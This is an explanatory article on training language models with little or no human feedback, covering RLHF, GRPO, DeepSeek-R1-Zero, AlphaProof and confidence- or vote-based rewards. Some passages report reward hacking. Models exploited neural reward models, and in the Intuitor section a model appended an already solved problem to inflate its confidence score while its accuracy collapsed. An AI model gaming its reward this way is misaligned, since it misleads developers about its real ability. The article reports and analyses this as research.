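# Training language models without human-annotated data or human feedback

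## Where people enter the training of a language model

Training without human-annotated data or human feedback is a family of methods for improving language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In ordinary training, developers pay people to write good answers for a model to copy and to judge the answers it produces. The newer methods use programs or models instead. A program can check the answer to a maths problem. A model can compare its own answers with each other, write new problems for itself or grade what another model wrote. Developers can also train a model on text generated by a model. Some papers in this field have "zero data" in their titles, but whether that description is accurate depends on which part of the training it covers.

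### Learning to predict, then learning to answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

In pretraining, developers start with random parameter values and run an enormous body of text through the model. After each batch, they adjust the parameters slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that came next. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the right answers. The result is a base model. It has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of mathematics, but it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Agentic Large Language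 Models* (2026), a textbook, describes base models as generally not yet suited to specific applications. Everything developers do afterwards to get useful behaviour, such as following instructions, is called post-training.

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. Someone supplies a question x, a worked line of reasoning c\* and an answer y\*, and training raises the probability of the model giving exactly that reply. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the loss as the average of −log π(c\*, y\* | x), where π is the model's probability. The loss is near zero if the demonstrated reply already has a probability near 1, and large if that probability is very low. The model learns to imitate the demonstrations through the same calculation as in pretraining, but on far less text, chosen more carefully.

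Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations. The model generates its own answers, a procedure assigns each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The model can therefore find solutions that nobody showed it. Because training responds only to the reward, the model can also learn to give bad answers that happen to score well, so the results depend heavily on where the reward comes from.

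*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with their data, code and intermediate versions. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled sources, including academic PDFs. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to build, including 47 for pretraining and the two shorter stages that complete the base model. Post-training of the whole family used 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which is less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Although a little post-training changes a model's behaviour a lot, removing every human contribution from that stage would leave more than 99% of the training text unchanged.

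### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's preferences. The newer methods are meant to replace it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic account of RLHF. OpenAI used it to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

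Most of the prompts, the requests that a model has to answer, came from customers trying out earlier versions in a web interface, where they repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI could train on their data. Contractors wrote others, because early on few people were sending instructions to GPT-3. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered the training prompts for personal information. The contractors, about 40 in all, came through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and OpenAI chose them with a screening test. They first wrote demonstrations of good replies. OpenAI used these for supervised fine-tuning on roughly 13,000 prompts, which produced a version that would follow instructions.

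Next came the rankings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine of the model's answers and put them in order. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the exercise yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. From these the team trained a reward model. This is a language model with a different last layer, so that instead of next-token probabilities it returns a single score r(x, y) for the answer y to the prompt x. Where the contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss is

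−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

with σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose the preferred answer scores one point higher. Then σ(1) is about 0.73, which amounts to a prediction that a person would choose that answer 73% of the time, and the loss is 0.31. Had the contractor chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pulled the two scores together.

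No person judges anything in the last step. The model answers prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scores the answers, and the proximal policy optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the scores. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from each score, β log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ), which grows as the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point; β sets how strict the penalty is. Without such a penalty, the model tends to learn to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

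Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they also preferred an InstructGPT with a hundredth of the parameters to that GPT-3. But the human feedback came from only a few dozen people, who agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and over 96% of the prompts were in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

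### What people supply

The contractors' work is the most visible human input. Other contributions are easier to miss, either because people make them for purposes other than training a model or because they go into the design of the process and never appear as data.

| Stage | What the model learns from | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of text | Web pages, books, papers and code; the rules for choosing and filtering them |
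| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with good replies | Prompts; demonstrations, sometimes with worked reasoning |
| RLHF | Scores from a reward model | Prompts; rankings; the instructions that tell raters what to prefer |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Scores from a fixed procedure | Problems; reference answers or tests; the checking program |
| All stages | | Goals, safety limits, training settings, and the benchmarks that decide which version to keep |

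The largest companies still draw on nearly all of this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include crawled web pages, conversations from users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (subject to their privacy settings), synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models, and material that experienced professionals created to represent real office work. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour). Both companies also train on text from other models alongside these human inputs, though neither document gives the proportions.

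*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the composition of the post-training data for Olmo 3, an open model whose data can be examined more closely. The data consists of 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Of the fine-tuning examples, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, and 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. In this data, users' requests are a far larger human contribution than volunteers' replies.

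Evaluating a claim of "zero data" requires knowing who wrote the text the base model learned from, the problems, the answers that count as correct, and the checks that turn an answer into a score. These checks may be a program, grading instructions or the rules of a game.

Methods with "zero" in their names can differ in where people enter the training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used no demonstrations but still took its problems and reference answers from outside, whereas the system in *Absolute Zero* writes its own problems and gets the answers by running code. Both started from pretrained base models.

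*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models, with 600 million parameters, pretrained entirely on synthetic text. They beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests, even after the comparison models had gone through a round of post-training. The synthetic corpus already contains instructions and answer formats, so the distinction between pretraining and post-training largely disappears. The corpus still depends indirectly on human authors, because the models that generated it learned to write from human text.

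Outsiders cannot check what many other base models were trained on. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments in reinforcement learning with automatic checks build on models whose developers keep the pretraining data secret. Ettinger's team deliberately mixed instructions and reasoning traces into the training of its own base model, in the stage just after pretraining. A base model may therefore have been trained on many worked solutions before any "zero" experiment begins.

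### A ladder of receding supervision

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 survey, offer a finer scale than "human" and "zero". They separate two axes. The reward axis concerns where the evaluation of an answer comes from. The experience axis concerns who sets the tasks and builds the environments, such as software or games, in which a model practises. Five levels run along these axes, and a model learning mathematics can illustrate them:

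- L0, per-instance human supervision. People have supplied a target for every training item, for example the correct answer to each problem or a preference between two solutions.
- L1, human-grounded evaluation. People's judgments go into a reusable grader or a written set of criteria, which can then mark any number of new solutions.
- L2, reward beyond human evaluation. The score comes from the model's confidence, from agreement among its answers, from an available reference text or from what happens when a program runs. The problems still mostly come from outside.
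- L3, experience beyond human design. The system now also generates or selects problems as it learns, within goals and limits that people set.
- L4, autonomous co-evolution. Problems, scoring and model all change together in a lasting loop, while people confine themselves to stating the aim, setting safety constraints and auditing from outside. The authors present this level as an ideal.

RLHF spans two levels because the contractors' rankings are L0 and the reward model that then scores thousands of answers on its own is L1. Yang, Fu and colleagues also count automatically checked mathematics as L0 whenever each problem arrives with its own reference answer. Although a program marks the answers without human help, someone has to supply a new reference answer for every new problem. They care about how widely the evidence applies, and a reference answer applies to only one problem, while the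 fixed rules of a game can be used to score any number of new attempts.

The ladder describes who does the recurring work during learning. The paper cautions that it "does not imply the absence of human-originated objectives, data, tools, or environments", and that a higher rung does not mean a more capable, reliable or better aligned model. One chart uses the labels "Human-free Reward" and "Human-free Experience" for brevity, but the paper adds that human influence remains.

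Fitting two axes onto one ladder is also somewhat awkward. A system can write its own problems, which belongs to L3, and still depend on a checker that people built carefully or a grader trained on human ratings. The survey therefore classifies each method by the part of the process that needs less human input, and notes the human input that remains. This is sensible, but readers learn less about a method from its rung alone than from the answers to the four questions.

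Each way of replacing human input brings its own kind of error. Training a model towards answers that agree with each other can reinforce a mistake they share. Incomplete tests can reward behaviour nobody intended, and problems generated by a model may be invalid, too easy or all alike.

### Why leave people out

The most obvious reason to train without human annotation or feedback is cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists detailed human feedback, preference data, expert annotations and step-by-step reasoning traces as expensive and scarce. InstructGPT suggests that the number of people need not be large. The greater difficulty is that they need more expertise as the model becomes more capable. Many people can say which of two short stories is better, but few can find the faulty step in a graduate-level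 proof. Zhao and colleagues add that developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy instead.

A second motive is the idea that human skill sets a ceiling. *DeepSeek-R1* states it most sharply, arguing that models which imitate human reasoning cannot do better than their examples and that human traces bring in cognitive biases. This argument has some force against imitation but is weaker against RLHF, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. Models reach the limit of human judgement later, and Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, expect this to happen when models reach human level in a field and feedback from people stops being informative. Zhao and colleagues extend the worry to the training problems, suggesting that a system more intelligent than people might learn little from problems that people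 set.

How much human reasoning patterns limit a model's performance is an empirical question. DeepSeek hypothesized that they do harm, but it then included thousands of examples of conversational, "human-aligned" reasoning in R1's training, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese.

The remaining motives concern people rather than the model, and they are claims that need testing. A model that trains on problems it generates itself might not need users' conversations, which would protect privacy by removing one source of personal data, though any personal data in the crawled pretraining text would remain. Collecting fewer ratings should spare annotators some tedious or distressing work, but it could equally mean less paid work, or different work writing problems, tests and grading criteria. Using a program to check arithmetic could also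 reduce bias, because the result doesn't depend on a rater's opinions about dialect or politics, which the 40 contractors behind InstructGPT presumably had. However, the base model is also trained on text containing many opinions, and most requests to a chatbot involve no arithmetic to check.

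## Rewards from answers that a program can check

When a maths problem has a known numerical answer, a short program can replace the contractors and reward model that judged InstructGPT's outputs. The program compares the model's final number with the reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score is called a verifiable reward, and the program is called a verifier. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used algorithm for learning from these scores.

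### One training step

The model answers the same question several times, say 16. The answers differ because the software picks each token partly by chance. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, and the software converts the rewards into "advantages":

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage.

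GRPO limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. It divides each answer's probability under the updated model by its probability when the model wrote it. Once this ratio rises above 1 + ε for a good answer, or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one, moving it further does not improve the training objective. With ε at 0.2, for example, there is no gain from making a correct answer more than 20% more probable. A second term in the objective penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, as in RLHF.

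GRPO uses the group average in place of a second model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, typically relies on a value model about as large as the model being trained to predict an answer's final score before the answer is finished. That is hard when the model being trained may take back what it wrote a thousand tokens earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less computation and tuning.

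The signal is crude, though, because every token in a correct answer gets the same +1.73, even the tokens of a false step that the model later corrected. A correct answer reached by luck also gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. If only 1 of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is +3.87, more than double what each correct answer gets when four are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that such questions can be the hardest, where a rare success is a strong training signal. But a single wrong answer on a question that the model otherwise gets right receives an equally large advantage of −3.87. *BioAlchemy* (2026), a project that turns biology papers into training questions, leaves the division out to avoid this bias.

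If all 16 answers get the same score, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a particular problem for tasks that are too simple or too difficult. It must happen often, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. So reinforcement learning can only start from a model that sometimes succeeds, and developers have to look for questions of the right difficulty. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the team had a model try each reasoning task eight times. They threw out tasks that it solved seven or eight times, along with faulty ones, and kept the 7,500 hardest of the rest. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a system that rewrites tasks to suit the model in training. In one case, the system made a programming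 task harder to lower the estimated success rate from 75% to 50%.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of how far this procedure can go without demonstrations. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Because a base model is not trained to answer questions, DeepSeek placed each question in a template that describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons inside one pair of tags and then answers inside another.

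Training used two equally weighted rewards. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the model's final answer with the reference in maths, and ran the model's code on test cases in programming. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them during long training runs.

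Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. This produced about 5.3 million answers, none of which a person had to mark. The drift penalty was weak (weight β = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from its starting point. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, excluding the cost of building the base model.

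The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with numerical answers for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several sampled answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

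The answers from DeepSeek's model grew steadily longer during training, though nobody had shown it how to reason at length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000, which DeepSeek presents as an "aha moment". Some of the late improvement came from a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

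The recipe did not work on every base model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and produced repetitive text as their answers grew longer. Gains came only at 32 billion parameters and above. However, the same report describes a successful run on another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its developer's instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math is specialized for mathematics, so a base model's earlier training probably matters as well as its size.

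R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because its base model had been trained mostly on those two languages and neither reward favoured keeping to one. Rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure the readable reasoning that people want, so for the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a trial on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent and left maths scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

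The narrowness of R1-Zero's skills is clearest in a comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model by conventional post-training.

| Test (score) | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese maths olympiad | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
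| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |

R1-Zero improved greatly on the kinds of tasks where a program had checked its answers during training, but did badly on other tasks. On IF-Eval, it scored below its base model's 58.6.

The table also gives some support to DeepSeek's hypothesis that human reasoning patterns hold a model back. The first intermediate version of R1, which had learned from thousands of conversational reasoning examples, fell to 59.0% on AIME while its IF-Eval score rose to 71.7. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of that dataset. Later stages made up the loss on AIME, but the finished R1 still scores below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science. The support isn't strong, because R1 differs from R1-Zero in several other ways.

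### Whose work went into it

R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations or human ratings, but asking who supplied the text, problems, answers and checks still reveals a good deal of human work.

The base model's text came from web pages and e-books, so people presumably wrote most of it. DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data, but an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Human feedback on OpenAI's models could therefore have influenced R1-Zero. DeepSeek also says the crawl contained so much maths and code that the base model had already seen a significant volume of reasoning traces, which makes it harder to say that R1-Zero discovered its methods unaided. The Qwen2-Math run partly addresses this concern. Qwen2-Math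 came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so it could not have copied o1's reasoning, although it could have learned from worked solutions by people.

As for the problems, DeepSeek's data recipe lists:

- 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads
- 17,000 coding problems, mostly or entirely of the kind set in programming competitions
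- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them in chemistry
- 15,000 logic questions, some from the web and some generated by programs

DeepSeek also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but it is unclear whether the 17,000 include them. The list adds up to 80,000 questions, but R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps covered its data 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions. The list may describe R1's training better than R1-Zero's.

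The maths questions came with reference answers. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Each science question had a recorded correct option, but some had only four options, so a random guess on those could earn the full reward a quarter of the time.

Programming answers had to be checked with tests instead, but the official tests for 7,655 of the competition problems are secret, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests and selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. Contestants presumably wrote those submissions, so the verifier was built partly from their work. DeepSeek's engineers supplied the template, the format rules and the programs that match answers and run code.

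R1's training involved people more directly. To make its first fine-tuning data, DeepSeek hired human annotators to rewrite some of R1-Zero's correct and readable reasoning traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces using these as examples, and people checked the results. Later stages used about 800,000 filtered samples and a reward model trained on AI-labelled preferences.

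DeepSeek concludes that the key to reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. This seems right about annotation, but exam setters, contest organisers and programmers produced most of the hard questions and much of what the verifier relies on. DeepSeek could reuse their work without asking for new labels.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

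A program can easily compare an answer with a reference, but somebody must solve the problem first. Problems whose answers can be checked without a known solution are more useful for training without human labels.

In integration, for example, finding a function whose derivative is x cos x takes some ingenuity, but differentiating a proposed answer takes only fixed rules. If the model proposes x sin x + cos x, a program can differentiate it to get sin x + x cos x − sin x, which simplifies to x cos x. The program can also check numerically, by estimating the slope of the proposed function at several points and comparing the results with the values of x cos x. Either check needs only the question and the proposed answer, so it works equally well for an integral that nobody has solved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025)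 mentions one method that trains a model on progressively simpler versions of an integral, with numerical checks as the reward.

Unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and examine its behavior, are a weaker kind of check because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. A failure proves that there is an error in the code or the test, but passing a test shows only that the code worked on that input. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and no test suite tries more than a tiny fraction of them.

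Formal proof closes this gap. In the programming language Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, roughly a specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example, proving that if a = b, then b = a. Lean displays the hypothesis a = b and the goal b = a. The user or a model enters a command called a tactic, which here reverses the hypothesis to prove the goal. Lean assembles the tactics into a complete proof object, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it. The kernel accepts valid proofs even if they are strange or ugly, and it should reject invalid ones. It can check a proof of any statement that can be written in Lean, including statements no one has proved before.

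Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof (Hubert et al.) with rewards from the kernel. AlphaProof searches through sequences of tactics, using a neural network with 3 billion parameters to suggest the next tactic and estimate how much work remains. Each tactic lowers the reward by one point, so training favours short proofs. The system tries to prove or disprove each statement, and the network learns from successful proofs and disproofs.

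AlphaProof's network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. These steps are human demonstrations, which R1-Zero did not use. To produce the training problems, a language model translated about 1 million questions from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations may have changed the meaning, but this did little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite claim that AlphaProof can try to prove or refute without a reference answer.

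Accurate translation matters much more when people care about a particular result. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a language model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted nearly all the wrong ones. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved three of the five problems after two to three days of additional training for each. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

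Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement written in Lean, but only a reader who understands both that statement and the original question can confirm that they mean the same thing. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that Lean's checks completely eliminate "hallucinations", which is true of the proof but not of the translation of the question into Lean.

### Beyond mathematics and code

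By 2026, developers were applying verifiable rewards to much more than math and programming. The simplest extensions still score answers with fixed rules. In *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026), a model proposes molecules, and chemistry software can check whether each one is chemically valid, scores at least 0.9 out of 1 on a formula for drug-likeness, and is similar enough to a given compound. Nobody needs to know a correct answer in advance, but only experiments could establish whether a molecule that passes these checks would work as a medicine.

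Other projects compare answers with scientific records. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards that give partial credit when a predicted set overlaps with the recorded one, or when a number falls within a tolerance. These rewards depend on earlier labelling by scientists, much as R1's maths rewards depended on answer keys.

A verifier can also score decisions. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) gives a model in a simulated laboratory a claimed treatment effect, the lab's own data and a budget for new experiments, and the model has to reach a conclusion. One model trained only on these replication tasks improved from 58% success after 8 updates to 72% after 16 on unseen simulated cases, while its success at comparing scientific methods fell from 17% to 13%. A model trained on both kinds of task reached 33% on the comparisons but only 58% on replication. These results are only suggestive,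 because each kind of training was run once and the drop from 17% to 13% amounts to three episodes out of 64. They fit the pattern of R1-Zero, which improved mostly at what its verifier checked.

Building these simulated settings, called environments, takes expert work. For *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026), ten specialists reviewed the steps a sound analysis should contain and the criteria for accepting them. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments, using about 30,500 of their 2.2 million tasks. Some financial environments score the model by its investment returns, games by the points it earns, and software projects by the share of tests that pass. The team built most of the environments itself and borrowed others, including a set from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that pairs tasks with verifiers. Nearly all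 the borrowed ones had problems. Some had incomplete instructions or no reference solution, and others rewarded the wrong behaviour. Zarov and colleagues report that making them usable took significant work.

Even a simple scoring rule can contain a value judgement, such as how likely a model should be to be right before it answers. In part of its training, *K2-Horizon* gives a model 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable question, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for admitting that it does not know. A model that maximises its expected score should therefore answer such questions whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right, but a hospital might want a very different threshold.

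Programs can check less on their own when tasks are further from arithmetic and code. For K2-Horizon's tasks with software tools, programs inspect the final state of a database, while a language model grades other aspects of the work. For office tasks, such as producing a report or a spreadsheet, a language model does all the grading. "Verifier" now refers both to a kernel that checks every step of a proof and to a language model that grades a document, though the language model's grade deserves less trust.

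The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality and should complement human feedback instead of replacing it. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this with experiments on small models. It reports that training with a verifier brought only limited gains on open-ended requests, whatever the training prompts, and that further gains required a reward model. More surprisingly, training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved maths and code nearly as much as training on maths problems with a verifier. The models wrote fairly short answers without extended reasoning, so this result may not carry over to a system like R1-Zero. If it does, checkable answers are less essential to better reasoning than DeepSeek's success suggests.

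## Rewards from a model's own agreement and confidence

Developers who have questions but nothing to check the answers against can compute a reward from the model's own outputs, called an intrinsic reward. Some intrinsic rewards measure how often the model's answers to a question agree with each other, and others measure how confident the model was while writing. Both assume that a model is right more often when its answers agree or its confidence is high. This is usually true enough at first for training to improve accuracy, but after long training on such a reward, agreement and confidence can stop predicting whether answers are correct.

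### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without the answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and a program extracts the final result from each one. The most common result becomes a pseudo-label ŷ, which training treats as correct. Each answer y_i then gets the reward

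r(y_i) = 1 if the final result of y_i equals ŷ, and 0 otherwise

GRPO updates the model using 32 of the 64 answers, much as in the training of R1-Zero. People still supply the questions and the rule for extracting a result, but no answer key. (R-Zero, a system in the next section, applies the same vote to questions that a model writes.)

The gains were large on maths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Scores on graduate-level science questions changed much less, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The models were tested on the same questions they had trained on, but a model trained on one maths test also improved on the others.

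Voting improves a model's answers without any training, but TTRL can make a model's single answers more accurate than the original model's votes. On AMC, an easier contest than AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers after training were more than 20 points more accurate than its initial votes among 16 answers. The votes also improve as the model does, so later pseudo-labels are better than early ones.

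TTRL also worked when most votes were wrong, which is more puzzling. On AIME 2024, the first votes picked the correct answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong vote a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 15, and ten attempts give 12 three times, 15 once and six other numbers once each. The vote wrongly picks 12, but the six other numbers still correctly get a reward of 0. The 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards were, though. The model started out right about 13% of the time, so a rule that gave every answer 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example, training makes only the wrong answer 12 more probable.

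### Rewarding confidence

Voting works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Confidence rewards avoid this restriction, because every piece of text that a model writes has token probabilities. Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses a score called self-certainty:

self-certainty(o | q) = −( 1 / (|o|·|V|) ) Σ_i Σ_j log( |V| · p(j | q, o_<i) )

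Here o is the answer to question q, |o| is its length in tokens, |V| is the vocabulary size, and p(j | q, o_<i) is the probability the model gives token j at position i. The score is 0 if the model gives every token the same probability, and it grows as the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of about 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 2.08. GRPO uses these scores in place of a verifier's.

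Entropy minimisation uses a more familiar measure of uncertainty:

r(x, y) = −( 1 / |y| ) Σ_t H_t, where H_t = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

H_t is the entropy of the prediction at position t. In the four-token example, it falls from 1.39 for equal probabilities to 0.94 and then 0.17. Variants of this reward use only the probabilities of the tokens the model picked, and either average their logarithms or multiply them together. A model can be very confident and still be wrong, so none of these scores is the probability that an answer is correct, as Yang and colleagues point out in their survey of receding supervision.

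Intuitor's developers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH with three different rewards and measured accuracy in per cent:

| Reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Match with true answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Match with most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
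| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well on maths as rewarding matches to the true answers, and it worked better on code, although none of the training problems involved code. Some of the gain from this kind of training must come from learning to respond sensibly at all. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B at first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and training raised its GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1%.

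Entropy minimisation has a less consistent record. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the early gains reported for it as encouraging, but in the Intuitor experiments it ended in what Zhao, Kang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

Intuitor can also lead to reward hacking. When a frozen copy of the base model computed the scores, the model in training began, after about 100 updates, to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its self-certainty while its accuracy collapsed. It did not happen when the current model scored its own answers, and Zhao, Kang and colleagues conclude that scoring this way prevents reward hacking. Longer runs by other researchers suggest that it only delays the hacking.

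### Sharpening

He and colleagues worked out what voting does to a model's answers on a single problem. They start from the usual objective, in which training maximises the average reward minus β times the drift from the previous model. For a fixed reward, the model that does best on this objective has a simple form:

π′(y | x) = π(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), and Z rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under majority voting, r is 1 for an answer that agrees with the vote and 0 for any other. The multiplier is therefore e^(1/β) for the majority answer and 1 for the rest. If the majority answer had total probability p, then Z = p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p, and its new probability is

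p′ = p·e^(1/β) / ( p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

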